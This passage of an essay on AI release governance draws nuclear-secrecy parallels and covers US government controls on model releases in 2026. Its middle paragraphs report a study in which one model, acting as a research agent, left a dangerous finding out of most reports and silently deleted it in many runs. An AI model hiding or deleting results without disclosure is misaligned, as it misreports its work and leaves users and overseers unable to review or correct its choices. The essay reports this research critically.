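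*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Someone would still have to assign each model to a tier, and developers would have to accept the decision. At a February 2026 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants thought industry forums and biologists' debates about restraint were promising examples but not sufficient. Several argued that the US government cannot rely on centralised secrecy, because private companies build the most advanced systems. In a paper for the meeting, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda pointed out that no single secret, if kept, could have stopped even the bomb from spreading. Governments have limited its spread mainly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and he thought computing power was a poor equivalent.

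If an AI system hid a result from its users, no committee would see it either. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) studied what AI models do when they make a dangerous discovery. Their paper, *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, begins with Szilard's secret patent. The researchers told four models to act as research agents that had made and verified a finding, such as a fast way to break widely used encryption. Each model could send one report. The prompt mentioned that reports often leaked to the military, but it never described the finding as dangerous.

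GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the runs it deleted the result without disclosing it. The other three models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always reported it when they did. The scenario was artificial, so these rates may not apply to real laboratories. The silent deletions differ from what Szilard did in 1940, when he left his reactor paper with an editor and told officials about it. A physicist could argue with him about whether to publish, but nobody can review a deletion they don't know about.

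### From company policy to government control

The US government began to take over some of these decisions in 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October, describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

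American physicists censored themselves for months before government contracts restricted what they could publish, and the Army's control was not complete until 1943. Anthropic restricted a model by its own choice and, about two months later, withdrew models under government pressure. The government's measures apply to the release of models, so companies can still decide which methods to publish and how much to reveal about their pace. The framework itself is partly secret. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.
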